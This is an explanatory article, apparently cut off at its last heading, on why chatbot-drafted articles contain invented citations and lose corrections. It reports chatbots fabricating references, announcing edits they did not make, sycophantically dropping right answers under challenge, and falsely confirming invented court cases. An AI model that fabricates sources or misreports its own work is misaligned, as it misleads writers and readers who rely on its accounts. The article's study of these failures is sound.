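# Invented citations and returning errors in chatbot-written articles: why corrections do not last

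## How a chatbot drafts and revises an article

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Journalists, researchers and many other professionals now use them to draft articles. The writer describes the piece, the chatbot returns a text, and the writer asks for changes until satisfied. Along the way, the chatbot may invent a reference, state a wrong date as fact, or repeat an error that the writer corrected two messages earlier. Similarly, if the writer bans a phrase or punctuation mark, the chatbot may leave it out of the next draft but use it again in a later one.

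If a human assistant invented citations or repeated corrected errors, we would suspect carelessness or a poor memory. Writers tend to treat a chatbot the same way and point out the error again. How well that works depends on how the chatbot processes corrections.

### Writing one token at a time

A chatbot's text is produced by a language model, a program that writes one token at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the text before it. A token is often a whole word, but can be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), the name "Chuck" is one token, the rarer surname "Mangione" is split into "Mang" and "ione", and "flugelhorn" takes four tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of 100 tokens to 75 words, so a 1,200-word article is about 1,600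 tokens long.

To write a sentence, the model computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sometimes one continuation is much more likely than the rest. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", after which nearly everyone expects "lamb". Other openings have several plausible continuations. "Instead of turning left, she turned" can continue with "right", "around" or "back". According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, this is why replies are partly random and the same question can get different answers.

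Many current models write out their reasoning, mostly hidden from the user, before the visible answer, and they generate both token by token. This process has no built-in step for looking up facts, although a chatbot with a search tool can add search results to the text it works from. The model generates the surnames, titles and years in a reference list the same way as any other words, so it can produce a convincing reference to a work that does not exist.

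### What the model receives for each reply

A conversation consists of turns, each a message from the user or the chatbot. The model starts afresh with every reply, although the exchange looks continuous on the screen. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless". Earlier messages affect a reply only if the software around the model sends them again, as text, with the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude and notes that the earlier replies in the history need not come from Claude. A programmer can write them, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own.

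The context is all the text the model is given when it writes a reply. It includes all earlier messages and drafts, any documents the writer has uploaded, and the standing instructions that the chatbot's maker places at the start. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that on recent Claude models it also includes, by default, the model's working from earlier turns, which is hidden from the writer. Anthropic and OpenAI both let programmers store the history on the company's servers and send only the newest message. The model still needs the earlier messages, and OpenAI still charges for all of them as input.

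The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can handle at once, including its reply. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text used to train the model. Its newer models have a window of a million tokens, and its others 200,000. If a chatbot writes a 1,600-token article and then rewrites it three times, the four versions total 6,400 tokens, less than one percent of the larger window and about three percent of the smaller. A full window is therefore unlikely to be why a correction to such an article disappears, unless the conversation also contains a lot of source material. In very long conversations, a chatbot may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). Even when a passage fits in the window, the model may not use it well, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows.

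### A constructed example

The following case is invented for illustration, and later sections return to it.

A writer asks a chatbot for a 1,200-word article about a city's bicycle-hire scheme, with ten numbered references. The writer checks the draft and then sends three requests, each in its own message:

1. Remove reference 7, because no such work exists.
2. Change the year in which the scheme opened from 2019 to 2021.
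3. Use no em dashes.

The opening year appears once, in the second paragraph. 2019 also appears in the reference list, where it is correct because reference 4 is a real report from that year. There are em dashes throughout the draft.

Correcting the date changes four characters in one place. Removing reference 7 is a bigger change than it looks, because it leaves a sentence in the article without support. References 8 to 10 also become 7 to 9, and their numbers in the text have to change to match. The ban on em dashes is a standing instruction, so it applies to every sentence in the current draft and every sentence the chatbot writes later in the conversation.

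### Where a correction goes

A language model does not learn from a conversation the way a colleague would. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, large sets of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The model uses these weights to write a reply, but a user's message does not change them. According to a University of Sydney article (2025), a chatbot may store information about its user in the application, but the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

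*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to give a model a fact. One is to train the model on the fact, which changes its weights; the model then has to answer questions without the fact in the prompt. The other is to leave the weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt with the question. A correction in a chat works the second way, so it can have an effect only while it is in the context, and only to the extent that the model uses it.

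Companies train models on some conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on what people write to it, if they allow this. But that training happens later, so it doesn't improve the current draft. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and insert them into new conversations, which adds text to the context but does not change the model's weights.

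The bicycle article shows what this means in practice. Suppose the chatbot answers each of the three requests by writing the whole article again, and carries out the first two correctly. When it begins the fourth version, in answer to the request about em dashes, its context contains the following:

| Text in the context | Opening year | Reference 7 | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2019 | present | many |
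| Request to remove reference 7 | none | named as invented | none |
| Second version | 2019 | gone | many |
| Request to change the date | both 2019 and 2021 | none | none |
| Third version | 2021 | gone | many |
| Request to use no em dashes | none | none | banned |

The context contains the wrong opening year three times and the right one twice. It also contains three complete drafts full of em dashes, followed by one short sentence against using them. These counts do not determine what the model will write, because the order of the messages and the wording of the requests also indicate which version is current, and a capable model can pick that up. But the correction does not remove the faulty draft from the context, so the model can still copy the old text. A later section discusses why it sometimes does.

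A user of OpenAI's forum complained of the same clutter after a change to ChatGPT's editing tools. In *Urgent Business Continuity Request*, the user objected that the chat history now mixed corrections and obsolete versions with the actual document, which was "buried inside hundreds of messages".

Instead of adding another message to the chat, a Claude user can edit an earlier one, which creates a different version of the chat, according to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* The writer of the bicycle article could add the year 2021 to the original request and have Claude draft the article again in a version of the chat that doesn't contain the faulty draft.

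### Full rewrite and targeted edit

Chatbots revise a text in two ways. In a full rewrite, the model writes the whole text again, including the parts nobody asked it to change. In a targeted edit, it replaces only a specified passage and leaves the rest exactly as it was.

To change the date in a full rewrite, the model produces some 1,600 tokens, of which only one or two need to differ. It has to reproduce all the others, choosing each one again from a new set of probabilities. Because the previous draft is in the context, the model is usually very likely to copy it, so long stretches may well come out word for word. But nothing guarantees an exact copy. A sentence can lose a qualifying phrase, or a figure can change, with nothing in the reply to draw attention to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Canvas, challenging Claude Artifacts* described how the draft sometimes changed drastically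 and sometimes only subtly, and how users had to scroll back and forth to find the differences.

In a targeted edit most of the text never passes through the model's output. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* shows how one common form of it works:

1. The software gives the model the current text of the file.
2. The model sends back a command with two strings, the exact old text (down to the spaces) and the new text.
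3. The software searches the file for the old text. If it finds exactly one match, it puts the new text in its place.
4. If it finds no match, or more than one, it should make no change and return an error message, so that the model can try again.

In the bicycle article, a command to replace "2019" would fail because that number also appears in reference 4. The model would have to specify a longer passage, such as "opened in 2019". The rest of the article stays identical because ordinary software leaves it unchanged and the model doesn't have to copy it. A targeted edit also adds only a few words of old and new text to the context, while a full rewrite adds another complete draft. The same tool has a command that creates a whole file from text the model supplies. A model that revises an article with that command has done a full rewrite, even if the writer asked for one small change.

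A targeted edit leaves the text outside the edited passage unchanged, but the article can still become inconsistent. If the model deletes only the entry for reference 7, a sentence in the article still cites it. Em dashes are hard to remove this way because they are scattered throughout the text, each needs its own replacement, and removing one often means rewriting the sentence around it.

Whether a chatbot rewrites a whole article or edits only part of it depends partly on the product. *Hands on with ChatGPT Canvas* (2024) criticized ChatGPT's plain chat of 2024 for rewriting the entire text with every edit. OpenAI then introduced canvas, a separate window for the document. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) reported that the model behind it was trained to make targeted edits when the user selected a passage and to favor rewrites otherwise. *Training the Canvas*, a lesson from an online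 course, adds that an instruction can also trigger a targeted edit if it clearly identifies what to change, such as a request to shorten the second paragraph.

OpenAI is phasing out Canvas. In the forum thread *Canvas again*, a reply to users who wanted it back referred them to the current editing options, called writing blocks, and gave no date for a successor. Writing blocks are editable areas inside the chat. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* tells users to select the text they want revised and choose "Ask for changes", or to select nothing if they want the whole draft revised. Users can also edit the block themselves, in which case the model writes nothing. Claude and Gemini Enterprise, Google's version for organizations, have a similar function for highlighted text in documents. According to Google's *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas*,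 Gemini Enterprise also has sliders that adjust the length and tone of a whole document.

Selecting a passage makes a targeted edit more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Google says its canvas uses search-and-replace edits for web apps that users build there, but for documents it describes only the highlighting, not how the edits are made. Asking for a targeted edit in words is even less reliable. A writer can type "change only the date" into a plain chat and get back the whole article, rewritten. Comparing the two versions is the only way to be sure that nothing else changed.

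### Four outcomes of a requested edit

When a writer asks for a change, one of four things happens:

- **The model never makes the edit.** The reply may announce that the opening year is now 2021 while the article still has 2019. Half-finished edits belong here too, for instance when reference 7 disappears from the list but a sentence goes on citing it.
- **The model makes the edit, and a later version loses it.** The third version of the bicycle article has 2021. The fourth, which the writer requested only to get rid of the em dashes, has 2019 again.
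- **The model makes the edit but damages something else.** It corrects the opening year and also changes the year of reference 4, which was right. Or it removes a pair of em dashes together with the words between them, "at least on weekdays", and the sentence now claims more than the evidence supports.
- **The model makes the edit, and it lasts.** The finished article gives 2021 as the opening year and 2019 as the year of reference 4, and nothing else has suffered.

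A regression is anything that was right or had been corrected in an earlier version but is wrong or missing in a later one. The return of 2019 in the second paragraph is a regression, and so is the new error in reference 4, even though the writer never mentioned that reference.

These failures come to light at different times. The writer can see that the model has not changed the date by checking the second paragraph straight after the reply. Damage may be anywhere in the article, so the writer has to read or compare the whole text to find it. A correction that gets lost later will pass every check on the day of the request, and the writer will notice the loss only by looking at the same spot again after further revisions. For the rule on em dashes, the writer also has to check paragraphs added later, which can break it as easily as old ones. Researchers who end an experiment after a single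 revision can count the edits a model failed to make and the damage it did, but they cannot tell whether the successful edits would have lasted.

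## Asking for a draft with references

The first draft of the bicycle article had ten references, and the seventh was a fabricated citation, meaning that the work it named does not exist. A faulty citation names a real work but gets its details wrong or is attached to a claim the work does not support. A writer can usually catch a fabricated citation within minutes by searching for the title, but may have to read the source to catch a faulty one.

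Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that resembles a reference list. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All were plausible as computer science dissertations, but the real one has another title and dates from 2001.

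The paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, explains such answers first by what a model can learn from text and then by how developers test it.

### Facts that follow no pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so a trained model seldom gets them wrong. But it can't infer a person's birthday from their name and profession, and if the training text never mentions the date, the model can rely only on the general form of a date. References also have a very regular form (surnames, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal), but which title belongs to which author is, like a birthday, a separate fact for every work.

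Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. Any language model can take it: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that, roughly,

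error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in the test.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test questions. An error that the model places above the threshold adds at least the threshold's value to the probability of writing something false, but it counts for only half as much in the test. The full formula subtracts two terms, both usually small for facts like birthdays. One is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is 1 to 364 for a person's birthday. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

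The paper's rule of thumb for facts of this kind is that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The opening year of a city's bicycle scheme could easily appear only once. A later version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts.

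References fit the rule less well, as the *Nature* article acknowledges. Scholars publicize their work, so a title tends to appear many times, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers. By the rule, models should make few mistakes with references, but they make many. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores such facts, since it is less reliable than a database of titles. Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation for fabricated citations, although models did worse on less-studied topics in a test described below.

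### Why the model does not leave a gap

A chatbot could write "I don't know" instead of inventing a title, and developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose their data and methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

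Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. With no penalty for errors, answering earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing pays at any confidence above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Now let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75 percent means a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here by mistake; the *Nature* version has 3.) The table gives the average score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

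| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty of 3 (threshold 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes more errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. The older model was slightly more accurate but made about three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 on a hundred questions and the newer model −4.

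The *Nature* article adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. All four models made fewer errors this way, but they also gave fewer right answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

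Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so a model that answered nothing would have scored higher. The experiment supports the claim that commonly used scores make a working remedy look bad. It does not test whether a model trained on different scores would invent fewer references.

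### Measuring how often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

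The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, although it answered only 24 percent of all the questions wrongly. By this definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33 percent. OpenAI uses nearly the same name for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which gives 75 and 26 percent for the same results.

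These two models' accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it lacks an answer. However, SimpleQA consists of short questions, so a rate of 33 percent on it does not mean that a model invents 33 percent of its references.

### Tests of generated references

To measure that, researchers have to ask for references and look up each one. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and searched databases and websites for all 636 works cited. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's referred to works that did not exist. Among the citations to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026)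 points out that the invented citations often joined the names of real authors to false titles, so recognizing an author's name is weak evidence that a citation is real.

Those models are long out of date. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia had a later model, GPT-4o, write reviews on three mental disorders. Of its 176 citations, 35 (19.9 percent) were to works that did not exist. Of the other 141, 45.4 percent contained errors. The remaining 77, fewer than half of the total, were both real and correct.

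The share of invented citations varied widely by topic. Of the citations on major depression, which has a very large literature, 4 of 68 were invented, compared with 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder. This would be expected if models do better with works that appear often in their training text, although the team compared only three topics. Specialized reviews had a higher share of invented citations than general ones (24 against 16.7 percent), but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

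GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, for 33 of the fabricated citations, and 21 of these DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A writer who checked only that the link opened a journal article would not have noticed that the reference was false.

Later figures are lower, but references still need checking. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) used questions based on American guidelines for orthopedic surgeons and found that 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.13 percent, were fabricated. If such errors were independent, slightly more than half of all lists of ten references would contain at least one fabricated reference. Fewer than half of the references were correct in all seven details checked, including the authors, year and page numbers. An earlier study of the smaller GPT-4o mini, also on orthopedic guidelines, found that 7.9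 percent of references were fabricated.

GPT-4o mini's rate was less than half of what the larger GPT-4o had in the Deakin study, so the subject and the request probably matter a great deal. These numbers therefore don't show a steady decline from 55 to 7 percent. Rates also vary widely between models. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 of them, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) puts their rates at between 14 and 95 percent. Asking for 10, 20 or 30 citations at a time made no consistent difference.

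### With web search

A search tool gives the model real titles and web addresses to copy, which reduces fabrication but does not end it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined commercial models and research agents, which are programs that run many searches before they write. Between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they cited were fabricated, even though they had real search results to use. The test covered single replies, and the paper warns that the problem may get worse over a longer conversation, which is how most articles are written.

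Kalai and colleagues offer one reason why search does not eliminate invented answers. When a search finds nothing convincing, a benchmark that does not penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing over leaving the answer blank.

A working web address shows only that a page exists, so a low rate of dead links doesn't show that the sources support the text. A page may not support the draft's claim, or may support it only with reservations that the draft leaves out. CiteME, an older benchmark, comes closer to testing this by having a model identify the work cited in a passage from a paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that in 2024 leading models named the right work in 4 to 18 percent of cases and a model with search tools in 35 percent, compared with 70 percent for human experts. Current models may well do better.

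### Fabricated references in published papers

Tests like these measure a model's output before anyone has checked it, whereas audits of published papers measure what remains after authors, and sometimes editors and reviewers, have read the reference list.

The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and three servers for preprints (papers posted before peer review). The team searched for each title in two scholarly databases, set aside items that were not academic works, and looked up what remained in Google Scholar. The share of references that failed this search stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. Some real references always fail because the title is garbled or the work is obscure, so the team counted only the excess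 over the earlier level as hallucinated. In August 2025 that excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law.

For 2025 as a whole, this comes to 146,932 invented references. The figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of identified works, and it assumes that the trend up to August continued to December. Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative because their search allowed for misspellings and checked only titles. They also accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed that multiple papers cited it, so they could have missed invented titles that several papers had copied from one another.

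Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. The typical case therefore resembles the bicycle article, with one false reference in an otherwise real list. When the team followed bioRxiv preprints to publication in journals, 85.3 percent of the unmatched references were still there.

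A second audit, *Fabricated citations* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. News reports give its results in different units. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) counts papers with at least one fabricated reference: one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. An interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, gives the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers: about 4 in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. The two sets of figures are consistent if an affected paper in 2026 had about 1.6 fabricated references on average. Both are rates per paper, not the share of references that are false.

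That share is far smaller than in the other audit. Topaz's team could check about 39 references per paper, so 56.9 per 10,000 papers is roughly one reference in 7,000, compared with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of one in 370 for PubMed Central. Much of the gap probably comes from the design of the *Lancet* audit. It left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references may well include most of the invented ones. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

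It is unclear how much of this is due to chatbots. The timing suggests they contribute, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts had wording typical of AI-assisted text. This is a correlation, though a causal link is plausible. Topaz, who began the audit after a journal editor queried a reference that a chatbot had invented in his own manuscript, told 林 that the study did not establish a cause. Paper mills, which sell ready-made manuscripts, also invent references and may use chatbots to do so.

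The two teams also give different reasons why the steep rise began only in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz points to the 100 to 200 days a biomedical paper usually takes to get through a journal, but this cannot explain the same delay on preprint servers, which have no such wait. Zhao and colleagues suspect newer tools that search for literature and compile references automatically. Neither audit recorded which program an author used or whether it had web access, so the data cannot show why the rise came so late or where any single false reference came from.

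### Wording the request

The surest way to lower the risk of invented citations is to find the sources before asking for a draft, give them to the chatbot and tell it to cite nothing else. This largely removes the need to produce titles from the model's weights, although the model can still misreport what a source says. If the chatbot has to find the sources itself, web search should be switched on.

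The request should also leave room for gaps. "Write 1,200 words with ten references" is like a test that gives no credit for a blank, since a list of eight would fail it. It is better to set no number and ask for the words "source needed" after any claim without a source. Going by the *Nature* experiment, this permission should make a model hold back more often, but not every time it ought to. Asking for five references instead of ten leaves fewer to check but does not make each one more reliable.

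Drafts on local and specialized subjects deserve the most suspicion. For the bicycle article, the writer could upload the city's reports on the scheme and have the chatbot work from those. The draft might then have six references and four sentences marked "source needed", and the writer would know which sentences to find sources for next.

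## Asking for an error to be corrected

The writer of the bicycle article has searched for reference 7 without finding it, and knows from the city's reports that the scheme opened in 2021. The writer could ask the chatbot "Are you sure about the opening year?", say "That's wrong", identify the error with "The opening year in the second paragraph is wrong", or correct it with "The scheme opened in 2021, not 2019". A human colleague could act on any of these messages by looking up the date. A chatbot without a search tool has only its weights and the context, and only the last message adds the correct year to the context.

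### What the message adds

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how much each part of such a message contributes. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then tried several different follow-ups to each answer, each in a separate copy of the conversation.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
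|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| The right answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 |
| The right answer, with a challenge | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |
| A wrong answer, with a challenge | 0 | 30 |

Telling the model that it was wrong, without giving the right answer, cut its accuracy from 59.5 to 30 percent. Giving the right answer corrected most errors, and adding a challenge made little difference. (The scoring method, not the model, accounts for at least four fifths of the 15 losses in that row.) But the model also accepted wrong answers. When one was plainly stated, it replaced 77 of the 119 right answers.

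All 81 answers were still wrong after the request to answer again, and Tran then tried other remedies on them. Repeating the request corrected one by the third answer, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Asking only the original question in a fresh chat corrected none, so clutter in the conversation was not why these errors persisted. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the phrasing, and tentative wording worked about as well as firm wording.

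Tran also let the model reply ABSTAIN if it was not confident. It did so for 94 percent of the 81 persistent errors, but also for 62 percent of the 114 questions it had answered correctly both times. It therefore withheld about 76 wrong answers and about 71 right ones, and it answered the remaining five or so of the 81 questions wrongly. Permission to write "source needed" may similarly lead a model to mark true claims, so a writer shouldn't assume that every claim marked this way is false.

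The "7B" stands for seven billion weights, far fewer than in the models behind the leading chatbots. Tran repeated the test on three other open models, the largest with 32 billion weights. On all three, each message that gave no answer repaired less than 15 percent of the persistent errors by the main scoring method. Giving the right answer repaired about 90 percent on two of the models. On the third, Mistral-7B, it repaired between 25 and 72 percent, depending on the phrasing and the scoring. All the questions had short answers, and Tran did not ask the models to reason step by step.

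The missing fact can also come from a document. Tran inserted one sentence from a retrieved text, which corrected 67 to 76 percent of the persistent errors when it contained the answer and 2 to 12 percent when it did not. Sentences without the answer also made 22 to 70 percent of previously right answers wrong. To correct the opening year, the writer should therefore paste in the line of the city's report that gives the date, not a general article about the scheme.

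### Asking "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested some larger models on about 5,100 math problems, roughly half of them unsolvable as worded. After each answer they tried three follow-ups. One was "Are you sure?", another repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was correct, and the third asked whether the answer shouldn't be 36, which was never right. The table gives the results for the solvable problems, with ranges across the three follow-ups.

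| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | about 5–10% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | about 5–10% | 0.3–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% | 1.7–2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 62–70% | 31–43% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | up to 62% | 8–37% |

The models that kept their right answers also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its errors, but it had few, and it lost roughly ten right answers for each error it corrected.

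Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for when a challenge pays. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the most favorable figures in the table put that limit at 93 percent. It had 98 percent right, so questioning every answer lowered its accuracy slightly. The same applies to an article that is mostly correct. "Are you sure?" after every paragraph puts many true statements at risk for the sake of a few false ones.

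Lee's own experiments were more encouraging when the model had room to reason. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2 percent when the limit was 1,024. With the higher limit, it also abandoned more right answers (13.6 percent, up from 8.4), but its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A writer who questions a passage should therefore not ask for a brief reply.

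This seems to contradict Tran's result, where a bare challenge turned six right answers into wrong ones for each error it corrected. Tran's models answered briefly, which may explain part of the difference. The type of question probably matters too. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is already in the context as one of four options, and the model only has to pick it out. The chatbot drafting the bicycle article has no list of possible opening years.

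The unsolvable problems are a closer match for an invented reference, because the right reply is that there is nothing to give. All five models still gave an answer more than half the time. GPT-4o then kept about three quarters of these wrong answers, whatever the follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 34 to 46 percent when the user only questioned the answer, but 13 percent when the user suggested 36, and it gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. If the writer is only guessing, a message such as "Shouldn't reference 7 be the 2018 report?" carries the same risk that the chatbot will adopt the guess.

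### What a model can correct by itself

A challenge without new facts can help if the model can work out the answer again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave commercial models an arithmetic task and then challenged their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculation in 15 percent of replies when it was not challenged. With four of six politely worded challenges, it showed its calculation in 70 to 91 percent of replies, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

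A model can't recalculate a date or a title in this way. If its weights do not contain the year the scheme opened, longer reasoning only produces another guess.

Models also tend to overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply and let the model continue. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but only 28 of the same errors in its own, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest commercial model Tsui reports.

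Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot, so the models evidently could correct these errors. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Examples written by reasoning models contain many such corrections, and models trained on them may do better.

This suggests pasting a doubtful paragraph into a new chat and presenting it as someone else's work. Doing so takes little effort but won't catch many errors. When Tsui took errors the models had made themselves, rather than planted ones, and presented them as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer, and an invented title is likely to be that kind of error.

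### Apologies and confirmations

Chatbots often respond to a challenge with "You're right" or an apology, but the model can produce these words without checking anything. In Lee's tests, the open model OLMo-2 began 80 percent of its replies with a concession. It abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers and corrected 33.7 percent of its wrong ones, so most of its concessions came without a change of answer. Huang and Zhang describe a reply in which Claude Haiku 4.5 announced a recalculation but showed none, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

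A chatbot can also seem to agree when it is disagreeing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often answer a user's false statement ambiguously, surrounding the correction with affirmative phrases. A writer who reads only the first line may wrongly think the chatbot has accepted a correction or confirmed a claim.

A chatbot's assurance that a citation is real deserves no more trust than its apology for an error. Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* describes a lawsuit against the airline Avianca in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Their only source for the claim that the cases existed was ChatGPT itself. They asked it whether the cases were real, it replied that they were, and they put screenshots of the reply in a court filing.

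The useful parts of a reply are those the writer can check, such as a link to a source, a written calculation or the changed passage.

### When the writer is mistaken

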